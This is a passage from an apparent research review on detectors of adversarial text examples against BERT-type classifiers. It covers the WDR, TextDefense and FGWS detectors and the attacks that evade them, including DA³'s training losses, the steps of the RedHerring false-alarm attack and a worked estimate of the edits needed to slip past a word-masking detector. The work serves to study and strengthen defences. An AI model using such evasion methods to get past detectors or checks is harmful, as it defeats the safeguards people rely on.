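| SST-2 | ALBERT | 92.7% | 72.5% |
| SST-2 | T5 | 93.2% | 80.4% |
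| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 94.0% | 80.8% |

On AG News the order is reversed, but the classifiers are within half a point of each other. The pattern may arise partly because a weaker classifier has more ordinary texts close to its decision boundary, where removing one word can change the prediction. The classifiers also differ in architecture and training, so accuracy may not be the cause.

Tuck and Verma (2025) make a different criticism in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, where they cite WDR and write that detectors based on output signals often overfit to particular attacks. They did not run WDR in their experiments, and its results on attacks it had not seen in training mostly suggest that it does not overfit in this way.

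### Which scores the detector uses

Mosca and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, to check whether WDR works for the reason its designers had in mind. Its good results alone could not prove this, because a trained set of decision trees does not explain its verdicts. The first three scores in the sorted list influenced the verdict most, and negative values there made a verdict of "adversarial" more likely. This fits the idea that a few words reveal an attack.

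After the first three positions, a later score can matter more than an earlier one. Mosca and colleagues think this is because two or three replacements are enough to fool the classifier on most texts, which leaves little to learn from the rest of the list. Sorting could also be the cause, because neighbouring scores in a sorted list are usually almost equal. A decision tree can use either one equally well, and SHAP assigns the importance to whichever the tree used. Either way, SHAP only describes what this detector uses, and other parts of the list may contain information that it ignores.

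### The cost of masking every word

WDR has to run the classifier once for each word. When Zhu and colleagues timed it on 2,444 AG News texts, the classifier alone took 8.9 seconds and WDR took 384.1 seconds. That is 43 times as long, about as expected for texts with a median length of 44 words. The factor would be several times higher for an IMDb review.

Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their detector, which also masked words one by one. They found that many words contribute nothing to detection and used gradients to skip them. Other detectors use gradients from the start.

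### TextShield and GradMask: importance from gradients

The gradient of the classifier's output with respect to a word's embedding measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that embedding. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every word, so the detector doesn't have to query the classifier separately for each word. However, it does need white-box access to the classifier.

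Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, start from the attacker's side. If an attacker follows the gradient, the words with the largest gradients change most, so large gradients may show where an attack took place. TextShield computes the importance of each word for the predicted class in four ways:

- the plain gradient
- the gradient with all negative parts removed
- a method that compares the text with a neutral reference input
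- the gradient averaged over a path from an empty embedding to the actual one

A separate recurrent network processes each of the four sequences in word order, and a final layer combines their outputs. TextShield therefore uses information about word order, which WDR discards.

If the detector flags a text, a second component replaces the most important words with their most frequent synonyms and classifies the result. This raised BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews altered by TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%.

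Shen and colleagues trained the detector on three attacks and tested it on a fourth. Its F1 was between 89.9 and 97.5, higher than WDR's in all 12 settings. This comparison is not another replication of WDR, because Shen and colleagues attribute their WDR figures to Mosca and colleagues. Some of those figures, though, are for an attack that Mosca and colleagues did not test.

Tuck and Verma rebuilt TextShield from its description because the official code was unavailable. The accuracy of their version ranged from 73% to 92% against three attacks on two newer classifiers, and was lowest on IMDb with the DeBERTa classifier. The classifiers, attacks and code all differ from those in the original experiments, so the lower figures can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

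GradMask, a simpler detector from 2022, masks the words with the largest gradients all at once and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, its AUC was between 93.7 and 98.2, similar to WDR's, and it took less than half as long.

GradMask worked best when it masked one word in nearly all settings, and two words against the stricter variant of TextFooler. When it masked more, false alarms sharply lowered its F1. Zhu and colleagues explain that the gradient identifies the words on which the current prediction depends. In an adversarial text these tend to be the attacker's replacements, but in an ordinary text they carry the meaning. Masking several of them makes the confidence collapse in both cases. GradMask would therefore have difficulty detecting an attack that it could undo only by masking many words.

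Finding the changed words is less of a problem, at least when there are few. Tuck and Verma ranked the words of adversarial Yelp reviews by gradient and looked at the top 20. When the attacker had changed up to six words, the top 20 included more than 80% of the changed words.

### TextDefense: importance spread over the whole text

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, read the importance scores in another way. (The lead authors of TextShield and TextDefense share a surname but are different people.) They delete each word and record the change in the probability of the predicted class, $s_i$. Then they combine all the scores into one number, which they call entropy:

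$$H = -\sum_i |s_i| \log |s_i|$$

If $H$ is above a threshold, the text counts as adversarial. The detector has no other trained part.

Unlike the probabilities in an ordinary entropy, the scores do not add up to 1, so this quantity measures how many words have a noticeable effect rather than how evenly importance is divided. The reported thresholds of 0.04 to 0.07 suggest that the program averages over the words instead of adding them up. If so, and if it uses natural logarithms, a 50-word text in which one word scores 0.9 and all others score zero gets only 0.002 and is not flagged. If twenty words score 0.2 each and the rest score zero, the text gets 0.13 and is flagged.

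The formula reflects what Shen and colleagues saw in their examples. In some ordinary texts, no single word mattered, because several clues supported the prediction. In others, a few relevant words mattered a lot and the rest hardly at all. In adversarial texts, many words had large scores, including irrelevant ones. The same pattern appears in Mosca and colleagues' review, with words like "absolutely" and "realized."

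TextDefense's AUC on Amazon product reviews averaged about 97. Two further results show that the signal does not come only from the words the attacker changed. Shen and colleagues tried other summaries of the scores, and the distance between the first and third quartiles was one of the best, with AUCs of 96.5 to 97.9, even though it ignores how large the highest quarter of the scores are. The full range from the lowest to the highest score did worse, at 88.9 to 92.9.

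They also computed the entropy from a few randomly chosen words. On the Amazon reviews, which average 88 words, using two words gave an AUC of 94.4, compared with 97.5 for all words. If an attacker has changed a tenth of a text's words, as TextFooler did in one of their tests, two random words will both be unaltered about 80% of the time.

The SHAP analysis of WDR and the results of TextDefense are compatible, though they seem to disagree about where the signal is. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction flips usually leaves the text near the decision boundary, where the attacker's words are decisive but many other words can also change the prediction. WDR's scores reflect both effects because each score is the margin that remains after a word is removed, and near the boundary all of these margins are low. An attack that spread its effect over more words but still stopped at the first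 flip would hide the influence of the attacker's words, but the margins would still be low across the text.

TextDefense also performed better when the victim classifier was more accurate. With 500 training texts, a Yelp classifier reached an accuracy of 91.2%, and TextDefense had an average AUC of 93.8. With 500,000 texts, the accuracy rose to 97.6% and the average AUC to 97.3. This supports the pattern in WDR's replications, this time with the same type of classifier throughout.

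Shen and colleagues reject gradients as a source of importance scores because TextDefense's AUC fell to between 12 and 26 when it used them. But an AUC that far below 50 means that adversarial texts generally got lower values than ordinary ones, so reversing the detector's verdicts would give an AUC between 74 and 88.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks, which are designed around a specific detector, to future work. TextShield was tested against many attacks, but the paper lists no adaptive ones, and Zhu and colleagues tested WDR and GradMask with existing attacks. Of these detectors, only TextDefense was tested against adaptive attacks.

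Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about TextDefense, wants to evade it, and may change at most 20% of the words. They ran nine published attacks against the protected classifier at several thresholds. A lower threshold makes the detector stricter.

| Threshold | False positive rate | TextFooler succeeds | BAE succeeds | At least one of nine attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no detector | – | 82.9% | 37.3% | 91.8% |
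| 0.07 | 9% | 36.7% | 13.1% | 55.0% |
| 0.04 | 17% | 11.0% | 3.1% | 25.0% |

The detector makes attacks much harder, but at a false positive rate of 9%, an attacker who can try all nine methods still succeeds on more than half of the texts. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because the attacks seem to have chosen words in their usual way, with the detector as an extra obstacle. A stronger attacker would choose each word partly for its effect on the entropy.

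Shen and colleagues also counted the changed words in a related comparison with adversarial training. When TextDefense protected the classifier, the share of words changed rose from 9.9% to 15.4% for TextFooler and from 8.5% to 12.2% for PWWS. So having to get past a detector of word importance led the attacks to change more words, although nobody had designed them to do so.

The detector did far worse in another experiment, where Shen and colleagues made the attacks continue after the prediction first flipped, until the probability of the true class had fallen below a target. The table below shows the results for TextFooler. Its last column gives the share of texts that a grammar classifier accepted.

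| Target probability | Attack succeeds | Words changed | TextDefense's AUC | Acceptable grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 93.0% | 13.1% | 93.0 | 41.5% |
| 0.10 | 90.9% | 16.0% | 86.0 | 36.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.0% | 19.5% | 78.3 | 30.0% |
| 0.02 | 76.2% | 23.3% | 66.2 | 21.8% |

At the last target, TextDefense's average AUC over three attacks was 64.5, which Shen and colleagues call almost unusable. They also point out how much the texts deteriorate.

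The attacks both moved the texts away from the decision boundary and changed more words, so the experiment does not show which of the two made detection harder. Distance alone can hide a word's influence from TextDefense, because TextDefense uses probabilities, which barely change when the classifier is very confident. But distance does not always protect an attack that depends on a few words. In Mosca and colleagues' attacked review, the probability of the true class was below 0.02, yet masking "tough" alone reversed the prediction.

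## How defences have shaped later attacks

Shen and colleagues adapted attacks to their own detector to test it. Mosca and colleagues expected attackers to do the same to detectors like WDR. In a short passage on ethics, they write that defences can "inspire and stimulate new and improved attack techniques". Their example is BAE, which uses BERT, an architecture that resists attacks relatively well, to produce very effective attacks. They add that defences like theirs could similarly lead to attacks that do not rely on a few words to change the logits.

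The argument is three sentences long, and BAE is its only evidence.

### Was BAE a response to a defence?

Garg and Ramakrishnan give a different reason for building BAE. They wanted to avoid the out-of-context synonyms that people can easily spot in attacks like TextFooler. Their introduction mentions no detector or other defence.

Mosca and colleagues seem to have had BERT's robustness in mind. BERT classifiers do withstand these attacks better than older networks. After the strongest version of BAE, a BERT classifier got 19.2% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts right, compared with 7.5% and 7.9% for two older types of network. Garg and Ramakrishnan think that BERT's size and its training on a large body of text may explain this. But BAE looks more like a by-product of progress in language models than a reaction to a defence. BERT's developers were not trying to stop attacks, and BAE uses BERT's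 ability to fill gaps, not its robustness. That ability would be just as useful to an attacker if BERT classifiers were easy to fool.

Human readers could count as a kind of detector, since Garg and Ramakrishnan wanted to get past them, and BAE would then loosely fit the general claim. But BAE doesn't support the idea that a detector of influential words will provoke attacks that spread their effect over many words.

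### FGWS, a detector that BAE evaded by accident

BAE does have a connection with a detector, though not the one Mosca and colleagues describe. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) introduced FGWS, the detector that Mosca and colleagues use as a baseline. Mozes and colleagues had noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. When PWWS attacked a classifier of IMDb reviews, the new words were on average almost 7 times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced, even excluding new words that never occurred there.

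FGWS tries to reverse this. It takes every word in the text whose frequency is below a threshold and looks for a more common word of similar meaning, using WordNet and a set of word embeddings. It swaps in the most common one it finds and runs the classifier on the new text $X'$. If $y$ is the class predicted for the original input $X$, FGWS flags the input when

$$p_y(X) - p_y(X') > \gamma.$$

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that the detector flags at most 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set. In one of their examples, a classifier labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changes the label to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happens to restore both original words, and the label returns to positive with 99.9% confidence.

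The rare words probably have little to do with what makes an attack work. Mozes and colleagues also tested a baseline that replaces random words with random synonyms. Its new words were about 25 times rarer than the originals, a much larger gap than for PWWS, probably because most synonyms of a common word are less common. FGWS therefore detects a trace of the synonym list, which an attacker who gets words from somewhere else may not leave.

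BAE gets its words from BERT, which prefers words that fit the context, and these are often common ones. Mosca and colleagues' tests of FGWS on DistilBERT classifiers show the effect:

| Dataset | Attack | F1 of FGWS | Recall of FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 89.5 | 82.7 |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| IMDb | BAE | 65.6 | 50.2 |
| AG News | PWWS | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| AG News | BAE | 55.8 | 44.0 |
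| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 78.9 | 67.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 29.4 | 18.5 |

A second table in Mosca and colleagues' paper gives the recall on IMDb with BAE as 55.2. On Rotten Tomatoes, FGWS missed more than four in five of BAE's texts. Mosca and colleagues attribute the decline to BAE's use of context. They did not measure word frequencies, so the explanation based on common words is plausible but untested.

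BAE cannot have been a response to FGWS, because the preprints of both papers date from April 2020 and FGWS appeared at a conference in 2021, after BAE. An attack can thus defeat a detector's cue without being designed to. An attack built for another purpose could also defeat WDR's cue if it happened to change many words slightly. BAE did not do so on IMDb, where WDR caught 96.3% of its texts.

In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues also tried to evade FGWS by limiting attacks to synonyms as common as the original word. The attacks became much weaker, because their fixed lists of synonyms left few candidates. BAE has no such list, so it avoids this particular restriction.

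### DA³, an attack designed to avoid detection

The Distribution-Aware Adversarial Attack, or DA³, is a clearer case of a detector shaping an attack. In *DA³*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) started from the observation that existing attacks were easy to detect. They examined texts made by BERT-Attack, another attack from 2020 that takes its words from BERT, and found that these differed from ordinary texts in two ways.

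The first was low confidence. The classifier gave most ordinary texts a probability above 0.9 for the predicted class. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs to compare for meaning, it gave most adversarial texts less than 0.6, as would be expected from attacks that stop as soon as the predicted class changes. The adversarial texts were also further from the training data in the classifier's internal representation, although on MRPC this difference was small. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little.

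DA³ fine-tunes a masked language model so that the words it proposes reduce both differences. For an altered text with internal representation $x$, the training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \frac{e^{p_{\text{true}}}}{e^{p_{\text{true}}} + e^{p_{\text{wrong}}}}, \qquad L_{\text{dist}} = \log\sqrt{(x-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)^{\top}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the probabilities of the true class and the attacker's class, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. $L_{\text{conf}}$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class, and $L_{\text{dist}}$ falls as the text moves closer to the training data.

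The two terms often moved in opposite directions during training. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because $L_{\text{dist}}$ pulls the text back towards its original form. If the model restored the original words, the text would look normal but no longer fool the classifier.

They also introduced a measure of success that takes detection into account, the non-detectable attack success rate. It is the share of all attacked texts that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. One detector flags texts with low confidence, and the other flags texts far from the training data. Both thresholds appear to allow false alarms on about 1% of the training texts. (The paper has "99% False Positive Rate", but a detector set that way would flag nearly everything.)

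The table gives results against BERT classifiers, in percent. DeepWordBug is a character-level attack that introduces typos.

| Dataset | Attack | Fools the classifier | And escapes the confidence detector | And escapes the distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 95.2 | 53.5 | 91.9 |
| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 81.9 | 57.6 | 80.8 |
| SST-2 | DA³ | 77.2 | 54.2 | 75.1 |
| MRPC | TextFooler | 96.7 | 58.4 | 91.6 |
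| MRPC | DeepWordBug | 88.6 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| MRPC | DA³ | 99.2 | 74.9 | 93.3 |

On SST-2 with the confidence detector, DA³ succeeds undetected only slightly more often than TextFooler and less often than DeepWordBug, whose typos a spell-checker might catch. The detector flags 30% of DA³'s successful texts, compared with 44% of TextFooler's, but DA³ fools the classifier less often in the first place, which cancels most of the gain. Across four datasets, DA³ succeeds undetected by the confidence detector most often on one with BERT as the classifier and on three with RoBERTa.

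Wang and colleagues also trained DA³ without the confidence term. On SST-2, this version fooled the classifier on 98.3% of texts, but the detector flagged 52% of the successful attacks. Undetected success was 47.3%, compared with 54.2% when the term was included. The term therefore helps the attack evade detection, as intended, but makes it fool the classifier much less often. On the other three datasets, the term raised undetected success by less than 2 points. A simpler training objective, which only pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, did better on SST-2, with 63.0% undetected success.

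DA³ supports the general part of Mosca and colleagues' claim, since detectors led its designers to build a new attack. But it hides low confidence and unusual representations rather than influential words. It still ranks the words in a text by importance, replaces the most important first and stops when the prediction flips, and it changes a relatively small share of the words. Wang and colleagues did not test DA³ against WDR. The confident errors DA³ causes may be harder for WDR to detect, but WDR might still find the most influential replacements.

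### RedHerring, an attack on trust in the detector

Detectors also give attackers a new target. The attack in Jonathan Rusert's *RedHerring Attack* makes the detector raise a false alarm while leaving the classifier's prediction correct. He imagines a spammer whose messages a detector keeps flagging for human review. The spammer floods the system with harmless messages that trigger the alarm. The moderators see that the classifier was right each time, stop trusting the detector, and eventually switch it off.

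RedHerring first finds the word whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence most. It inserts a mask next to this word and uses BERT to suggest words to fill it, much as one of BAE's modes does. If a suggestion triggers the detector and leaves the classifier's label unchanged, the attack keeps it and stops. Otherwise it keeps the suggestion that brings the detector closest to reporting an attack and moves on to the next word. The attacker needs to see the scores of both programs but not their parameters. In one example, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" in a film review was enough to make the detector WDR report an attack with 80% confidence, while the classifier remained 93% confident in the right label.

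Rusert tested the attack on WDR, FGWS and UAPAD, a detector that adds a fixed disturbance to the input and checks whether the prediction changes. The table of results gives these average drops in the detectors' accuracy on texts that had not been altered to fool the classifier:

| Detector | Average drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| WDR | 38.7 |
| FGWS | 62.3 |
| UAPAD | 39.0 |

The drop for FGWS is 61 points in the paper's introduction and 60 in its conclusion, while the drop for UAPAD is 36 points in the introduction and 37 in the conclusion. On AG News, UAPAD's drop is 35 points in the text but 45.3 in the table. The table's figures are probably right, because they match the accuracies listed before and after the attack. WDR's drop is about 39 points throughout.

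WDR's accuracy fell most on short texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, it fell to between 6% and 16%, so WDR raised a false alarm for at least 84% of the texts. On the longer IMDb reviews, it still judged 60% to 75% correctly. The classifiers' accuracy rose slightly, because the attack rejects any word that would cause an error but accepts words that correct one.

Three people then judged whether texts were under attack after seeing the labels from both programs. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and only 41% of RedHerring texts. The detector is correct to flag the RedHerring texts, since they have been altered, but a moderator who sees a sensible sentence with the correct label cannot tell that.

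As a simple countermeasure, Rusert proposes overruling the detector whenever the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. Ordinary attacks usually leave that confidence low, but RedHerring does not. With a threshold of about 0.9 on AG News, FGWS's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 82.6% on RedHerring texts but fell from 96.8% to 88.9% on PWWS texts. WDR gained somewhat less.

With this countermeasure, an attacker can bypass the detector by making the classifier more than 90% confident in the wrong class. In Mosca and colleagues' film review example, the classifier was 98% confident in the wrong label. Masking "tough" reverses that prediction, so WDR detects the attack from its scores, but the confidence check would let the review through. Rusert tested the check against PWWS, but not against attacks that continue past the decision boundary.

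Retraining did not help much either. Rusert added RedHerring texts to WDR's training data and ran the attack again on new Rotten Tomatoes texts. The retrained detectors judged 12% to 16% of them correctly, up from 3% to 11%.

The result most relevant to spread attacks is that an attacker can steer WDR's output by including it in a word-by-word search. RedHerring does this to raise an alarm. A spread attack would have to avoid an alarm while also making the classifier err, which is probably harder because the change that causes the error also tends to raise the alarm.

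### What happened to detectors for images

The record of attackers responding to detectors is longer for image classifiers than for text. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all of them. Six performed significantly worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know they existed. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors, five made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

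Carlini and Wagner's main technique was to combine the classifier and the detector into one function. This function has the classifier's original classes plus an extra one, which it outputs whenever the detector would flag the input. A standard attack aimed at one of the original classes then has to fool both the classifier and the detector. One of the ten defences they tested trained the classifier itself to recognize adversarial images as an extra class. It detected 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to be only 10% larger than without the defence.

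Some detectors relied on incidental features of the data. One worked on handwritten digits because the pixels at the edges of such images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks usually changed them. On colour photographs, this difference between normal and attacked images disappeared. FGWS similarly relies on rare words, which appear because attacks choose replacements from synonym lists.

#### A detector that resembled WDR

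Among the work that encouraged Mosca and colleagues to use logits was *The Odds are Odd*, an image detector from 2019. It adds random noise $\delta$ to an image $x$ and measures how the logits react. For the predicted class $y$ and any other class $i$, it computes

$$\bar{\Delta}_{i} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

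and flags the image if this value is too high for any $i$. The second term, $s_2$, is the lead of the predicted class without noise. The first term is the average lead of class $i$ under noise, so the sum is the amount of its lead that the predicted class loses. WDR masks a word where this detector adds noise, and it looks only at the lead that remains.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) worked out why existing attacks failed against this defence. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change end near the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the prediction, so $s_1$ is high. Attacks that maximize the classifier's error produce abnormally confident predictions, so $s_2$ is high. A successful attack therefore had to produce images with normal confidence and a normal reaction to noise.

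They therefore picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered the image under attack until its logits matched:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over many samples of noise, the detector caught none.

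Mosca and colleagues cite this paper when they call for tests against adaptive attacks. It shows that an unusual reaction of the logits can be a product of existing attacks rather than a necessary feature of adversarial examples. This raises a concern about WDR, but it does not show that WDR would fail in the same way, because a text attacker cannot simply follow a gradient and would have to control the logits whichever word is masked.

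*The Odds are Odd* was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied and bypassed. The designers of nearly all thirteen had already run adaptive tests, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it enough to fit the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

#### A dispute over an interpretability-based detector

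Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) is a detector of adversarial images for face recognition. It finds the neurons that respond to features people recognize, such as eyes and noses, strengthens them and weakens the others. If this changes the prediction, AmI flags the image. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) showed that it is not, using an attack he had not adapted to AmI. He generated images that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence, checked whether AmI flagged them, and tried again if it did. This took a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final images, although it wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary ones.

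Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) partly defended the detector in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They found that AmI's performance depends heavily on a setting that controls how much it strengthens neurons. With the default value of 60, they confirmed Carlini's results but could not reproduce AmI's published ones. With a value of 5, AmI caught the adversarial images it had previously missed.

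This does not restore confidence in AmI, because Ma and colleagues changed the detector after the attack and did not attack it again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on broken defences, requires an adaptive attack to take account of the new version if a defence changes after its evaluation. Ma and colleagues also give no false alarm rate for the new setting, and a detector that strengthens some neurons more aggressively may well disturb a greater number of ordinary images.

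#### A theoretical reason for doubt

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier. Suppose that for any input altered by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, either the existing classifier predicts correctly or the detector raises an alarm. When an attacker moves an input by at most $\epsilon/2$, the new classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input for an input that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's predicted class. The search always succeeds because the original input is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other input it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so its predicted class must also be correct.

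The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is useful for checking published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. More likely, the tests behind those claims were too weak.

The proof works for any proper measure of distance, including the number of replaced words. A detector that stopped every attack of up to ten replacements would therefore imply a classifier that withstands any attack of up to five. WDR's results do not imply that such a classifier exists, because Mosca and colleagues tested four particular attacks and made no claim about all possible ones.

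#### Automating the attacker's work

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own careful analysis. Javier Rando, one of WDR's designers, later helped test whether language models could do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences against adversarial examples and asked them to break the defences. The agent that did best on simplified exercises solved 75% of them but broke only 13% of the real defences. An agent with a stronger model broke 21%.

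These figures are from March 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming and research since then. If an agent can now read a detector's description and write an attack for it, a detector that no human has bothered to attack is less safe than it would have been in 2022.

### Whether to keep defences secret

The standard view in security is that a defence should not rely on secrecy, even if publishing it helps attackers. This view comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public, as *The Taboo Trap* (2018) puts his principle. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning in their 2019 guidelines and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker can only send queries.

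The cases above give more specific reasons to doubt that secrecy would work. BAE evaded FGWS without being designed to, and Carlini attacked AmI without taking the detector into account, so secrecy would not have prevented either. An attacker can also learn by trial and error. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* describes users who reword a rejected post until the platform's classifier accepts it, without needing to know how the classifier works.

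Carlini and Wagner measured how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker lacks the defender's exact model. They trained two copies of a defended classifier on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed changes more than twice as large as an attack with full access. This was also true without the defence, and adding the defence increased the necessary change by only 4%.

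Publication also shows defenders which defences fail. Carlini thanked AmI's designers for releasing the code that he used to break it, and Tramèr and colleagues could study all thirteen defences because the designers had published their code or supplied it on request. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits this openness with making tests against fully informed attackers common. A company that kept a weak detector secret would miss out on such tests and might keep relying on the detector. Mosca and colleagues released WDR's code with their warning.

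Kerckhoffs's principle allows for a secret key, and some researchers have built defences around one. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, published their algorithm but made the classifier depend on a key. The defence worked well against the best-known attacks when the attacker did not have the key. *The Taboo Trap* describes a detector that monitors the activity of neurons inside the classifier and uses a key to determine which ones it checks and how. A vendor could give different customers different keys and change a key after an attack.

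A text detector could also use randomness, for example by checking a random selection of words each time. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep fresh random values secret, as long as the attacker is assumed to know how they are generated. But the detector in *The Odds are Odd* drew new noise for every image, and Tramèr and colleagues still defeated it by finding images that passed under almost any noise. To defeat a text detector with random checks, an attacker would similarly have to produce texts in which hardly any selection of words looks suspicious.

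## What it would take to spread the effect over many words

To get past a detector that masks words one at a time, an attack has to keep the prediction wrong whichever word the detector masks. A short, simplified calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates how many edits this takes and how far they must push the text past the decision boundary.

### An additive model

Suppose there are two classes. The original text has a margin of $B$ for the true class and the attacked text has a margin of $M$ for the wrong class, so the edits have shifted the margin by $B + M$ in total. Suppose also that the effects of the $k$ edits simply add up, that all of them are equally large, and that masking an edited word cancels its effect and does nothing else. Masking one edited word then leaves the wrong class with a margin of

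$$M - \frac{B+M}{k}.$$

This is positive only if

$$k > 1 + \frac{B}{M}.$$

The attacker does best when every edit has the same effect. If the effects differ, at least one is above the average, and masking that word lowers the margin further.

Mosca and colleagues' example film review has a starting margin of $B = 6.89$. The model gives the following numbers for this margin.

| Margin of the wrong class ($M$) | Probability of the wrong class | Edits needed | Shift per edit |
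|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52% | 70 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 62% | 15 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 73% | 8 | 0.99 |
| 2.00 | 88% | 5 | 1.78 |
| 4.02 | 98% | 3 | 3.64 |
| 6.89 | 99.9% | 3 | 4.59 |

The more confident the classifier is in its error, the fewer edits the attacker needs and the larger each can be. The actual attack on this review reached a margin of 4.02, and at that margin three equal edits would have been enough.

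Stopping at the first flip is the worst case for the attacker, because undoing the last edit always restores the correct prediction. If all the edits shift the margin equally, one more edit is enough to prevent this. Suppose each edit lowers the margin by 1. Seven edits take the review from 6.89 to −0.11, and masking any one of them restores the correct prediction. An eighth edit takes it to −1.11, so masking any one edit leaves the prediction wrong, though only by 0.11.

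### Positive scores can still look suspicious

WDR would probably flag that text anyway. Its decision trees take the whole sorted list of scores as input, and eight scores of 0.11 are very different from the scores of a confidently classified review.

In the original review, masking "worst" leaves a margin of 3.43, and masking any of the other three words in Mosca and colleagues' table leaves at least 6.76. Suppose an attacker makes the classifier as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one, so that $M = 6.89$. If four edits contribute equally to this change, masking any one of them leaves a margin of 3.45, about the same as masking "worst" did. But the attacked review would then have four words that each roughly halve the margin when masked, while the table shows only one in the original.

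The attacker could copy the original scores more closely by making one edit as influential as "worst", with a shift of 3.46, and keeping the others at 0.13, the effect of masking "sick". Reaching the total shift of 13.78 would then take about 80 small edits on top of the large one, which is more than a third of the words in an IMDb review of average length.

The true number could be far lower, because the table covers only four words of the review. Other words, such as "trash", may matter as much as "worst", and each would allow the attacker another large edit. The attacker also needs only a list of scores that the detector accepts, not an exact copy, and the detector relies mostly on the first three scores. The model's estimate at this level of confidence therefore ranges from about 4 edits to about 80.

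### Edits can depend on each other

Real edits do not simply add up. The attack on the review shifted the margin by 10.91 in total, but masking "tough" shifts it back by 7.66 and masking "silly" by 6.77, which makes 14.43. The margins of "negative" in the two versions of the review show why:

| Version | Nothing masked | "worst" or "tough" masked | "sick" or "silly" masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.89 | 3.43 | 6.76 |
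| Attacked | −4.02 | 3.64 | 2.75 |

When "tough" is masked, the attacked review is slightly more negative than the original, so replacing "sick" with "silly" achieves nothing on its own. When "silly" is masked, the attack lowers the margin from 6.76 to 2.75, which is not enough to change the prediction. The attack therefore needs both edits. If an attacker added more edits that were all necessary in this way, the attack would involve many words, but masking any one of them would still undo it.

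The classifier's output may change more sharply near its decision boundary than far from it. That would also explain why the untouched word "absolutely" hardly mattered before the attack but mattered a lot afterwards. If so, pushing the text further past the boundary would hide the edits better than the additive model predicts.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, studied when effects add up. They define $f(S)$ as the highest output for the attacker's class that an attacker can reach by editing only the words in a set $S$. Replacing the classifier with a linear approximation around the original text makes $f(S)$ a sum of one fixed number per word, as in the additive model. They consider this approximation unrealistic because it is good only close to the original text, and even synonyms can be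 far apart in the space of word embeddings.

They find it more natural to assume diminishing returns, which means that an edit adds less when the text already contains more edits. For any two sets $X \subseteq Y$ and a word $i$ outside both,

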